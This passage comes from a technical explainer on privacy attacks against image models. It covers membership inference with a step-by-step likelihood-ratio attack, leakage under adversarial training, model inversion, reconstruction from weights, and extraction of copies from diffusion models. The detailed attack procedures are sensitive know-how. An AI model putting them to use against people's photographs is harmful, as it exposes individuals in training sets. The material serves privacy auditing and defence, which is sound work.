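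With real models too, an attack with a higher AUC can detect fewer members at a low false positive rate. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) ran several attacks on the same CIFAR-10 classifiers. An attack that applied one confidence threshold to every picture had an AUC of 0.60, meaning it had a 60% chance of scoring a random member above a random non-member. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected only 0.097% of members, no better than chance. Another attack had a lower AUC, 0.56, but detected 3.3% of members at the same false positive rate.

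A reassuring score may also just mean that the attack was weak. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) retested a defence called MemGuard, which adds noise to a model's outputs. On one dataset, MemGuard's developers had reported an attack accuracy of 50.3%, but simple attacks with a separate threshold for each class reached 74.2%. The paper also estimated the risk for each training example and found that it varied widely within the same model. An average score therefore can't show that a model protects everyone in its training set, as the EDPB requires of an anonymous model.

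### The likelihood-ratio attack, step by step

A model may be confident about a picture because it trained on it, or because the picture is easy. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, separates these explanations by finding out how models treat that particular picture when they have and haven't trained on it. To test Maria's portrait, an attacker would proceed as follows:

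1. Collect pictures similar to the target model's training data, add the portrait, and train many "shadow models" on random halves of the collection, copying the target's design and training method as closely as possible. Jebreel and Sánchez used 256, so that each picture was in the training sets of 128 models and missing from the other 128.
2. Run the portrait through every shadow model and record *p*, the confidence in the correct label. Convert it to a score, φ = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This spreads out values near 100%, so that 99% becomes 4.6 and 99.9% becomes 6.9.
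3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the portrait and another to the scores from models that did not.
4. Query the target model with the portrait, convert its confidence in the same way, and divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\varphi_{\text{target}};\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\varphi_{\text{target}};\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

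5. Flag the portrait as a member if Λ is above a threshold, set high enough that very few non-members exceed it.

Suppose the correct label is "gown". Shadow models that never saw the portrait have an average score of 1.39, which corresponds to 80% confidence. Those that trained on it average 4.60, or 99%. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model is 98% confident, its score is 3.89 and Λ is about 18, so this score is about 18 times as likely from a model that trained on the portrait as from one that didn't. A clear photograph of a stop sign might also get 98%, but if shadow models reach 98% with or without training on it, Λ is about 1 and the confidence is no evidence of membership.

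Attackers strengthen the signal by also querying the target model with slightly shifted and mirrored copies of the picture. The "offline" version of the attack, which had the AUC of 0.56, needs less compute because it trains only models without the picture. It then checks whether the target's confidence is unusually high compared with theirs.

LiRA most easily identifies training images that a model would probably get wrong if it had not trained on them, so an unusual portrait is usually more exposed than an ordinary one. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) found that the training images with the highest LiRA scores had a low loss on the target model but a high loss on models trained without them.

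### Adversarial training makes members easier to detect

There are two reasons to expect robust models to leak more about which images they were trained on. Adversarial training trains the model to keep its predictions stable in a small region around each training image, which gives that image more influence on the weights. Much of this stability does not carry over to new images, so an attack tends to change the model's predictions less on training images than on others.

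Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, measured the effect with six robust training methods. They classed a picture as a training image if the model's confidence in the correct label exceeded a threshold. They also tried a new version of this test that alters the picture adversarially before measuring confidence. They expected a robust model to withstand the alteration more often on pictures it was trained on.

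The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the better of the two attacks on each model. TRADES uses the same kind of stability penalty as robust self-training. Distributional adversarial training penalises large changes to the image instead of setting a strict limit on their size.

| Training method | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Attack accuracy | Attacker's advantage |
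|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 57.4% | 14.86% |
| Standard adversarial training | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% | 51.34% |
| TRADES | 76.1% | 46.5% | 67.1% | 34.16% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 40.6% | 25.9% | 67.2% | 34.32% |

For standard adversarial training, the gap in the model's accuracy on altered training and non-training pictures is enough to explain nearly all of the leakage. An attacker who alters each picture and flags it as a training image if the model still classifies it correctly would flag 96.1% of training images and 46.6% of others, an advantage of 49.5%. The best confidence threshold raised that advantage only to 51.34%.

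Two further experiments by Song and colleagues support this link. Attack accuracy was 67.2% when they made adversarial versions of half the training images, 72.2% with three quarters, and 75.7% with all of them. When they raised the limit on pixel changes from 2/255 to 4/255 and then 8/255, the gap in robust accuracy grew from 18 to 30 to 49 points, and attack accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.4% to 75.7%. The gap does not fully explain the leakage, however, because distributional adversarial training had a gap of only 15 points but leaked about as much as TRADES.

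To check how much single images influence a model, the team removed ten training images at a time, one from each class, and retrained. They did this six times, covering 60 images. Confidence in the removed images changed more in the robust model than in the ordinary one. Larger networks also leaked more, which is a problem because robust training needs large networks to fit its training data.

The risk differed a lot between classes. A stronger attack, which tried to push each picture towards each of the nine wrong labels in turn, was 90.6% accurate for cats and 68.9% accurate for cars. A rough guess at the limit on pixel changes used in training worked about as well as knowing the exact limit.

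The Yale Face collection contains 2,414 photographs of 38 people under different lighting. The attack's advantage on this collection rose from 11.7% for the ordinary model to 37.7% with adversarial training and 52.1% with a method that trains on a provable worst case. But all 38 people appeared in both the training and test sets, so the attack tested whether a specific photograph was used in training, not whether a person was included.

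Song and colleagues conclude that all six methods increase the risk, but their results on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, are mixed. The three methods without a provable guarantee raised attack accuracy from 57.1% for the ordinary model to between 58.8% and 64.5%, while the three provable methods lowered it to between 50.6% and 52.7%. Models trained with the provable methods fitted even their training images poorly, so there was less for an attacker to detect. One provable method did increase leakage on a smaller set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which it could fit.

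Making a model more robust does not necessarily make it leak more about its training images. TRADES matched the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training on test images and gave the attacker a much smaller advantage. Song and colleagues also added a penalty that keeps the model's internal outputs similar for original and altered images. On Yale Face, robust accuracy rose from 77.6% to 88.5%, while attack accuracy fell from 68.8% to 63.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy rose by more than ten points and attack accuracy fell from 64.5% to 51.5%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell by four points.

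Another defence divides the model's raw outputs by a constant, the temperature, to make its reported confidence less extreme. In tests, this lowered attack accuracy without changing any predicted labels. It is a weak defence if the model reports all its probabilities, because an attacker who guesses the constant can reverse the calculation.

These experiments show that adversarial training can make it easier to infer whether an image was in the training set. They don't show how many people an attacker could identify with few false alarms. They used no extra images, and they measured average accuracy at the threshold that worked best on the images being tested. The simple rule above wrongly flags almost half of all non-members, so it would be poor evidence about any particular person.

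### Whether more training images lower the risk

If the gap in robust accuracy causes most of the leakage, adding images should reduce it by narrowing the gap. Carmon and colleagues raised robust accuracy on test images by about seven points with 500,000 scraped images. By this argument, a developer who scrapes more images increases collection risk but reduces leakage risk for each person.

There is a mathematical case for this in a very simple setting. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, studied linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of an example's features to a known value. They calculated how much higher the loss on example *i* is, on average, when the model has not trained on it:

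$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\ell_i] \approx \frac{2\,\varepsilon_i^2\,h_i}{n - p}$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *p* the number of features. The error ε*ᵢ* is how far the example's value lies from what the true relationship predicts, and *hᵢ* measures how unusual its features are. When *n* is much larger than *p*, using ten times as many examples reduces the difference to about a tenth, so an attacker has a smaller difference to detect.

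Under the formula, an example with an *hᵢ* ten times as high as another's needs about ten times as much data for the same protection. A larger training set can also lower the risk for each picture without reducing the number of exposed pictures. If detection rates fell in proportion to this difference, a set ten times as large would contain the same expected number of detectable pictures, because each would be a tenth as likely to be detected.

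Neural networks often have more weights than training images, so the formula does not apply to them directly, but the results of Song and colleagues are consistent with it. Attack accuracy was 71.5% for an ordinary classifier trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 57.4% for one trained on all 50,000. The classifier trained on fewer images was also a much smaller network, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of training data.

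The content of the added pictures matters as well as their number. Dodd and colleagues argue that a picture is hard to detect when similar training pictures already determine how the model treats it. Half a million extra photographs of cats and trucks may therefore do little to make a person's photograph harder to detect if it resembles none of them.

Robust self-training probably makes some of its training images easier to detect than others, depending on whether they were labeled or scraped. In Carmon and colleagues' method, a labeled image counted ten times as much as a pseudo-labeled one, so each scraped image should have had less influence on the model. But some pseudo-labels were wrong, and if a model is oddly confident that a picture of a lizard shows a frog, the most likely reason may be that it was trained on that picture with that label. A developer should therefore measure detection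 rates for labeled and scraped images separately, and test scraped images with both their pseudo-labels and their correct labels.

Song and colleagues did not use extra images, and Jebreel and Sánchez did not use adversarial training, so neither study gives a detection rate for a robust model trained on scraped images. Training the same robust network with and without the scraped images and running LiRA on both would answer the question directly.

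### Models trained on billions of web pictures

Training at web scale uses each picture only a few times. ΔCLIP trained on each image-text pair about four times on average, whereas models trained on CIFAR-10 often go through the whole collection a hundred times or more. Fewer repetitions should leave a weaker trace of each picture in the model, except for pictures with many copies in the collection.

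One test of a model at this scale found almost no sign of which images it was trained on. In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) built a chat model that answers questions about pictures. Its image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, is a CLIP-type network trained on about 2.3 billion image-text pairs from LAION-2B-en. The team took 1,000 pictures from that collection and 1,000 from COYO-700M, which other researchers scraped around the same time. Ten attacks based on the chat model's word probabilities had AUCs between 0.450 and 0.526. At an FPR of 5%, the best attack detected 7.8% of members.

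This is encouraging for people in very large collections, but it is a weak test of the encoder. The attacks measured the chat model's text, not the encoder's own output, and none of them compared models trained with and without a given picture, which LiRA does. The encoder also had no adversarial training. The team removed only exact copies when checking that the COYO pictures were not in the training data. Both collections come from the web, so some "non-members" may have been in LAION as resized or resaved files, which would make any attack look less accurate than it is.

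Testing may work better with several pictures of the same person. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked LLaVA, a widely used vision-language chat model, focusing on instruction tuning, a late stage of training on pictures paired with questions and answers. For single examples, comparing the model's reply with the answer in the training data gave an AUC of only 0.567. For sets of five examples that were either all members or all non-members, they reached an AUC above 0.8.

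Hu and colleagues' method uses the temperature setting, which here controls how randomly the model picks its words. As the temperature rises, the model's replies become less similar to the recorded answers, and the similarity falls further for examples the model trained on. They trained a classifier to recognise this pattern across a set of examples, such as a lung cancer patient's X-rays from repeated examinations. A similar test could reveal that Maria's forty wedding photographs were used in training, even if no single photograph were enough to show it. But the attack used the answers that accompany instruction-tuning pictures, and a scraped photograph usually has only a caption or a pseudo-label.

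### How ordinary precautions weaken the attack

Many published LiRA results come from models that were far more confident about their training images than about new ones. Jebreel and Sánchez tested what happens when developers take the usual steps to prevent this. Their original CIFAR-10 classifier followed the setup of the first LiRA paper. For the regularized version, they altered the training images in more ways, including rotating them and pasting parts of one into another. They also used stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The last version was a different network, already trained on ImageNet, which they briefly trained further on CIFAR-10 with similar precautions.

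The table shows the share of members detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Standard LiRA separately estimates the spread of scores for each picture, and the fixed-spread version uses one estimate for all pictures.

| Classifier | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | Detected, standard LiRA | Detected, fixed spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.27% | 9.14% |
| Regularized | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.72% | 3.48% |
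| Regularized and pretrained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.52% | 0.83% |

With these precautions, accuracy rose and leakage fell, so the developer did not have to trade one for the other here. The fixed-spread attack worked better than the standard attack on the two improved classifiers, and a sensible attacker would switch to it, so the real reduction in leakage is somewhat smaller than in the standard figures.

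The pretraining result calls for more caution because the last classifier also had a different network design, which may explain some of the difference. More importantly, Jebreel and Sánchez tested only whether the CIFAR-10 pictures were detectable, not the ImageNet pictures used for pretraining. When a developer pretrains on scraped photographs and finishes on a small, clean collection, most of the strangers appear in the pretraining images, the stage this experiment did not test.

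Training images of road signs were harder to detect, even without the extra precautions. On GTSRB, a collection of about 52,000 traffic-sign pictures, LiRA detected only 0.27% of training images without the precautions and 0.11% with precautions and pretraining, which is close to chance. These results are encouraging for a laboratory like the one in Lyon, but they come from ordinary classifiers. Adversarial training tends to bring back the gap between performance on training and test images that these precautions reduce, so a robust road-sign model needs its own test.

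### How likely a flagged picture is to be a member

Most evaluations use equal numbers of members and non-members. Outside the laboratory, members are usually a small minority of the pictures someone might test, and then even a low FPR can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If a share π of the candidates are members, the chance that a flagged picture is one of them is

$$P(\text{member} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

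Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 pictures, 1,000 of which were in the training set. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack wrongly flags 99 of the other 99,000. The number of training pictures it correctly flags depends on the classifier.

| Classifier | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged picture is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 103 | 99 | 51% |
| Regularized | 27 | 99 | 22% |
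| Regularized and pretrained | 5 | 99 | 5% |

Jebreel and Sánchez measured almost the same chances, 51%, 22% and 5%, when they set the threshold using only shadow models, as an outsider would have to. None of these classifiers had adversarial training. On the robust model of Song and colleagues, simply flagging every altered picture that the model still classifies correctly would do worse, at about 2%, despite that rule's large advantage. LiRA might do much better on that model.

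An attacker can be more confident that a flagged picture is a member if the threshold is stricter. Jebreel and Sánchez also tried a threshold that aimed for an FPR of only 0.001%. When 1% of the pictures tested were members, an average of 95% of flagged pictures were members for the original classifier, 67% for the regularized one and 49% for the pretrained one. But the attack missed nearly all members, detecting fewer than one in a thousand in the pretrained classifier.

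The results at this threshold are also unstable. Each model had about 25,000 non-members, and 0.001% of that is a quarter of an image, so a single false alarm exceeds the target. Across the 256 attacked classifiers, the chance for the pretrained version varied by about 45 percentage points either way. An attacker with only one target model could not tell whether the threshold had worked well on it.

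Most attackers can't usefully search a huge pool for training pictures. If a developer secretly trained on 500,000 pictures from CommonPool, only about one in 25,600 of the pool's pictures would be in the training set. Even at the original classifier's detection rate, fewer than 1% of flagged pictures would be correct. A positive result is more reliable when the attacker already has other information. An employer who suspects that a worker attended a particular clinic might put the chance that the worker's picture was used at 50%. A positive result at an FPR of 0.1% would then raise it to 99% for the original classifier and 84% for the pretrained one. A developer should therefore report the chance that a flagged picture was used in training for several values of π, including the high ones that apply to a targeted person.

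### The cost of a strong test

Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 shadow models on CIFAR-10 in about 29 hours, or around seven minutes each. Robust models take far longer to train. Repeating the final step of Carmon and colleagues' training 256 times on the same machine would take about ten months, and repeating ΔCLIP's training run as many times would take nearly five years. A developer can train fewer or smaller shadow models, but a low detection rate is then weaker evidence that the model doesn't reveal its training images.

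The ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss is a rough guide to its exposure and can be calculated without shadow models. Jebreel and Sánchez compared 41 configurations and found that LiRA generally detected more members when the test loss was many times the training loss. Models with a ratio below 2 were much less exposed. But on CIFAR-100, pretraining raised the ratio from 1.5 to 1.8 while the detection rate fell from 3.1% to 2.4%. For a robust model, it would be sensible to calculate the ratio on attacked images too, because its training and test results differ most on those images.

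Dodd and colleagues propose a more precise estimate for image classifiers. The developer finds a loss that almost no training image exceeds, then measures the share of test images that exceed it. Across ten network designs and four datasets, this estimate predicted LiRA's detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. The estimate is accurate enough to identify a model that leaks badly, but it can't show that a well-regularized model is safe, because the detection rate for such a model may itself be below 3.6%.

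Developers might also use LiRA to find which people need more protection, but one run is not enough to identify them. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the procedure 12 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random starting points and splits. At the strict threshold, LiRA flagged 4,833 pictures in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. Rankings from most to least exposed were steadier, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. A developer would therefore do better to protect a broad group at the top of the ranking than the few pictures flagged in a single run. Someone whose picture is detectable in the released model is still exposed, even if other runs would not flag it.

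### Tests that detect something other than membership

A membership test is only meaningful if the images in the training set (members) and those outside it (non-members) are otherwise alike. For models with secret training data, researchers have often used recent pictures as non-members, since the model can't have trained on them. But recent pictures may differ from older ones in subject, camera or style, and an attack can detect those differences rather than membership.

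Miyamoto and colleagues found an extreme case in VL-MIA, an earlier benchmark for chat models that read pictures. One part of it compares Flickr photographs used in training with photographs collected later. Without using the chat models, the team trained a simple classifier on DINOv2's output for these photographs, and it told the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.949. That beat the best attack on the chat models originally reported for VL-MIA, which reached 0.82. In another part of the benchmark, which compares training pictures with AI-generated ones, the classifier reached 0.729.

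In the benchmark that Miyamoto and colleagues built to replace it, the same check gave AUCs between 0.515 and 0.583, a large improvement but not a perfect match. The highest value came from the pictures for the training stage that connects the image encoder to the language model. On those pictures, one attack had an AUC of 0.407, far enough below 0.5 to show that it tended to rank non-members above members. Reversing its answers would give 0.593. The attack's result may well reflect the remaining difference between the two sources.

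Miyamoto and colleagues recommend running this picture-only check before every membership test. It would also matter in a dispute. If Maria's lawyer compared a model's confidence on her wedding pictures with its confidence on another photographer's pictures of a wedding five years later, a difference might show only that the two weddings looked different. Photographs from Maria's wedding that never went online would make a much fairer comparison.

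People can also tamper with the image being tested. In *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed that tiny, invisible changes to an image can make leading tests wrongly identify it as part of the training data, and proposed a way to detect such changes. An auditor using a membership test to settle a complaint should therefore work from an original file with a known history, not a copy that either side prepared for the test.

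## Testing whether training images can be reconstructed

An attacker needs a copy of a picture to run a membership test on it. Data extraction, which means recovering the content of training examples from a model, would be worse for Maria, because an attacker could learn what her portrait shows without ever having had a copy. Researchers have used the phrase "reconstructing training data" for very different results, most of them much less alarming than the phrase suggests.

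### A typical image, a likeness or a copy

Suppose a classifier was trained on Maria's portrait, labeled "gown", and an attack on it produces a picture of a woman in a gown. The picture might show only what the "gown" class generally looks like. Researchers can establish that by showing that people or another classifier recognise a gown. Such a picture exposes nobody unless the class itself is sensitive.

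The reconstruction might instead be a recognisable likeness, with Maria's face in a pose she never took. The test is whether someone who knows her, or a face-recognition system, picks her out from many strangers far more often than with pictures from a model that never trained on her. Without that comparison, the resemblance could be due to chance or the attacker's own tools.

A near-copy of a bride's portrait reproduces that particular photograph, including details unrelated to gowns, such as the arrangement of flowers behind her. Researchers have to show that the reconstructed image matches her portrait much more closely than it matches other wedding photographs, including some that the model never trained on.

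### Why robust classifiers give clearer pictures

Model inversion starts from a blank or random image and changes its pixels until the classifier is as sure as possible that it shows a chosen class *c*. Each step is

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x z_c(x_t)\big)$$

where *z_c* is the model's raw score for the class, ∇ₓ*z_c* is the change in pixels that raises the score fastest, and η is the step size. "Clip" keeps every pixel within the valid range. This is almost the calculation that produces an adversarial example, but without a limit on how far the image may change.

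Adjusting an image to raise an ordinary classifier's score for a class produces mostly noise, because faint, meaningless patterns can make the score high long before the image looks like anything. Adversarial training makes a model ignore those patterns, so the score rises only when the image gains features that people can also see, such as a beak or a wing.

In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) compared two ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers with an adversarially trained one. With images that started as plain gray, the ordinary network of the same design classified its image as a bird within 3 steps, while the robust network took 1,136. The ordinary network's image was full of repeating fractal patterns, but the robust network's showed a single bird with a blue neck and a black body.

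To test how close these images were to real ones, the team used each network's internal features to find the most similar training picture, then measured the pixel distance between the two. The average distance was 82.4 for the robust network and 97.1 and 132.5 for the ordinary ones. The training pictures closest to the robust network's bird image showed birds with the same colouring.

This is good evidence that reconstruction produces typical images of a class, but weak evidence that it copies particular training images. Any reconstruction will have a closest training image, whether or not it is a copy, and the comparison included no birds that the network had not trained on. Backgrounds appeared only where a whole class shared them, such as water around ships, and writing on trucks came out as blurred lines. The reconstructed bird scored 44 on the robust network, while real training images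 averaged 7, so it looks more like an exaggerated bird than a photograph of one. Mejia and colleagues say that better measures are needed to distinguish a specific training sample from a trend in the dataset.

### Likenesses from face classifiers

When each class in a classifier is one person, a typical image of that class looks like that person. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied this case in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, using classifiers trained to identify celebrities. Their attacks require full access to the model's weights and use a separate image generator to restrict the search to realistic faces. An attack counts as successful if another face classifier identifies the reconstructed face as the targeted person.

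A model can reveal a person's likeness without storing a complete photograph. Torp and colleagues deleted more than 97% of the pixels in every training image before training, and the attack still succeeded 59.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% against a model of about the same accuracy trained on the full images.

They also trained a network on photographs with randomly shuffled names, which it could fit only by memorizing each picture. It learned 99.6% of the shuffled labels, yet inversion failed completely, because a class of random strangers has no typical face to find. The experiment shows that inversion is the wrong tool for detecting memorized photographs, but it doesn't rule out extracting them another way.

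To test the link with robustness directly, the team trained networks to rely on the kind of invisible patterns that adversarial training suppresses. The attack's success rate fell from 84% to 6.5%. This supports the explanation of why robust models give clearer pictures, although the experiment made ordinary models less robust rather than more.

Tests of adversarially trained face classifiers give contradictory results, depending on the judge of the reconstructed faces. *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that leakage may increase when adversarial training allows larger changes to the image. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) used two classifiers, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, to judge the same reconstructed faces. They also tried stronger attacks, with a different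 loss and larger steps. The table shows how often each judge named the right person.

| Attacked model | Standard attack, ordinary judge | Standard attack, robust judge | Strongest attack, ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 46.3% | 96.9% |
| Adversarially trained, smaller limit | 67.6% | 93.4% | 84.2% |
| Adversarially trained, larger limit | 43.0% | 90.1% | 63.2% |

Adversarial training appeared to protect the people in the training set when an ordinary model judged the reconstructions, but to roughly double their exposure when a robust model did. Smith and colleagues treat neither result as definitive. The robust judge may be better at detecting the visible features people use to recognise someone they know, or it may only share the quirks of the robust models being tested. A third measure was the distance between faces in a face-recognition network, where a lower score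 means a closer likeness. It gave 0.806 for the ordinary model, 0.758 for the robust model with the smaller limit and 0.849 for the one with the larger limit. Asking people to pick the right celebrity from a line-up would be more convincing than any of these measures.

The risk that inverting a classifier will reveal personal data depends on what its classes represent. The Lyon laboratory's classifier has a class for stop signs but none for individual people such as Maria, so inverting it should produce typical road signs. The risk would be much greater for a company that fine-tunes a robust model to recognise its employees, because each class would represent a person.

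### Near-copies from very small networks

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) went further in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* and recovered near-copies of training pictures from a classifier's weights. They relied on a theorem about certain simple networks. If such a network separates two classes and trains until its loss is almost zero, its weights θ approach a sum over the training images, apart from their overall scale:

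$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta;\, x_i)$$

Here Φ is the network's output for image *xᵢ*, *yᵢ* is the image's label (+1 or −1), and ∇_θΦ is how the output changes with each weight in θ. The non-negative number λᵢ sets how much the image counts. It is zero for every image except those on the margin, the ones closest to being misclassified. The attacker knows θ and searches for images and values of λ that make the equation hold.

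The team trained a network to tell animals from vehicles using 500 CIFAR-10 pictures and a million passes through the data. They then searched for those pictures starting from 1,000 random candidates, repeated the search 100 times, and recovered dozens of them. The recovered pictures were noisy, but each clearly matched a particular training image. Ordinary model inversion on the same kind of network produced only blurry averages.

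The size of the training set matters because the equation supplies one condition for each weight, while each picture adds 3,072 unknown values. This network has about 4.1 million weights. A set of 500 pictures has about 1.5 million unknowns, and all 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures would have 154 million. Comparing these counts is only a rough guide, since the values in real pictures are not arbitrary and only pictures on the margin affect the sum. But recovery did become harder as Haim and colleagues added training images. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reports that, with 100 examples, reconstructions improved as the network became wider.

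Progress towards realistic models has been slow. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the method to 5,000 images and more than two classes, but left network designs used in practice to future work. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), such attacks were still limited to a few thousand examples and mostly to simple networks.

An attacker would also struggle to tell which reconstructions are accurate. Haim and colleagues chose their best reconstructions by comparing them with the real training images, which an attacker does not have. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove that, without prior knowledge about the images, many wrong sets of images fit the equation as well as the true set. For example, if two training images have the same label and activate the same units in the network, a blend of them can take their place,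 so an attacker could recover a face that mixes two people and have no way to tell.

Haim and colleagues got better reconstructions from networks that had trained for longer, while Refael and colleagues argue that such networks are harder to attack. Their conclusions may differ because Haim's attack used prior knowledge of the range of pixel values, while Refael's proofs leave such knowledge out. In the Refael team's CIFAR experiments, reconstructions were further from the real images when the attacker knew less about that range.

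These experiments used far fewer images than the 550,000 that Carmon and colleagues used to train their robust classifier. The theorem also describes ordinary training, in which the images stay the same from one pass to the next, whereas adversarial training keeps altering them. The experiments don't show whether those changes would blur the reconstructions.

### Naming the object from its background

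Encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP turn an image into a list of numbers, so they have no class score to maximize and cannot generate images. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) tested encoders trained on images alone in a different way, by checking whether part of a training image's background was enough to reveal the object in front of it.

Researchers divided a face-blurred version of ImageNet into three separate sets. They trained one encoder on the first set and another, in the same way, on the second. They took a photograph from the first set, cropped out a piece that did not overlap the labeled object, and gave that piece to both encoders. For each encoder, they found the pictures in the third set whose encodings were most similar to that of the piece, and used those pictures' labels to guess the missing object.

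The second encoder is there to rule out ordinary correlation, such as the likelihood that a basketball player is holding a basketball. In one case, a patch of plain water led to pictures of dams with the first encoder, but to pictures of sea turtles and submarines with the second. The first encoder had evidently retained the link between this water and a photograph of a dam.

When the encoders were trained with VICReg, one of the methods tested, only the first encoder identified the object in more than 15% of the training pictures after 1,000 passes. Only the second encoder was right for under 5% of them, which measures how often this happens by chance. Meehan and colleagues conclude that the first encoder had memorized at least 10% of its training set in this sense. Nearly 95% of its guesses were right for the 1% of pictures where its confidence was highest, so an attacker could tell which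 guesses to trust.

The encoder can also retain more than the class label. Given only the background of a badger photograph, the first encoder led to images of the correct species, European or American, although ImageNet puts both in one class.

The team's main score is the gap in accuracy between the two encoders on the 20% of pictures about which each is most confident. The score rose from under 10% to over 30% as training increased from 250 to 1,000 passes, but hardly changed as the number of pictures rose from 100,000 to 500,000. Scores ranged from 8% to 33% depending on the training method. Using the output of an earlier layer lowered the score, though the team could still reconstruct some training images from that output.

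Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) adapted the test to CLIP-type models in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*. They give the model a caption instead of a background, retrieve the public pictures that best match the caption, and count how many of the original photograph's objects also appear in those pictures. A caption rarely lists everything in a photograph, so if a model trained on the photograph recovers more of the unlisted objects than a model that was not, it has retained something about it. They found significant memorization in models trained on as many as 50 million image–caption pairs. Randomly masking words in the captions during training considerably reduced memorization but moderately lowered performance.

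Both tests need a second encoder, which few people can afford to train for a model like DINOv2. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a simple classifier that learns to guess the object from the background. Its accuracy shows how well the object can be guessed from correlation alone, and the same classifier can be used for every encoder trained on the same data. The two versions gave similar overall results on models where both could be run. The researchers then tested released models for the first time and found that they memorize particular pictures, but less than similar models trained on a subset of the data.

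This is encouraging for large collections, but it seems to conflict with the earlier finding that training set size hardly mattered. The benefit may appear only above 500,000 images, or it may come from another difference in how developers trained the released models.

The scores also depend on the test. The déjà vu test and another measure of memorization give different results on encoders that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures. These encoders get much higher déjà vu scores than encoders trained in other ways, according to *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024), perhaps because guessing an object from its surroundings resembles their training task. The caption version of the test counts objects but ignores where they are and what they look like, as *Captured by Captions* (2025) points out, so it can miss memorization of those details.

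These tests show that an encoder has linked two parts of one photograph, but none of them recovers the photograph itself. Meehan and colleagues did draw a picture of the missing object, but they used a separate generator trained on their public set. The link can still harm someone. Meehan and colleagues warn that a model might associate a person's face with the place or activity in a photograph, so a picture of the garden at Maria's wedding might be used to identify the people who stood in it. They tested objects and animals, with human faces blurred, so their 10% figure does not measure the share of people at risk. An adversarially trained encoder such as ΔCLIP would need its own test.

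### Copies from image generators

Image generators give the clearest evidence of near-copies, because they output pictures directly. The best-known study is *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini, Jamie Hayes and colleagues. They chose the 350,000 most repeated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each one's caption, 175 million in all. A generator normally produces varied images from the same caption, so when many of the 500 were almost identical, the researchers suspected a memorized picture and compared the result with the original.

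The researchers found 94 near-copies under a strict limit on pixel differences, and 109 when they also counted matches confirmed by eye. More than half of the extracted pictures showed a recognisable person. The 94 amount to about one in 3,700 of the pictures tried, but that rate does not apply to the whole training set because the researchers had picked the most repeated pictures.

Rare pictures can be reconstructed too. The same team tested Google's Imagen on the 500 training pictures that looked least like the rest and recovered three, each of which appeared only once in the data. They recovered none of the 10,000 pictures chosen in the same way for Stable Diffusion.

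"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports a test on CIFAR-10, where the researchers could train their own diffusion models and check the output against every training image. They recovered 1,280 of the 50,000 images. After removing 5,275 near-duplicates from the dataset and retraining, they recovered 986. The share of the training set recovered fell from 2.6% to 2.2%, so most of the copying on this small collection had some cause other than duplicates.

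Whether a diffusion model copies its training images depends partly on how long it trains and how many images it trains on. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues found that a model first learns to make good new images and only later starts to copy its training images. As they enlarged the training set, the time needed to make good images stayed about the same, but the time before copying began grew in proportion to the number of images. A hospital that trains a generator on a few hundred scans, hoping to share generated scans instead of real ones, therefore has very little time to stop training before copying begins.

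A diffusion model can copy pictures that are repeated in its training set while producing new images of everything else. A large training set therefore does not protect a portrait that appears in it two hundred times.

### Real photographs in a generated training set

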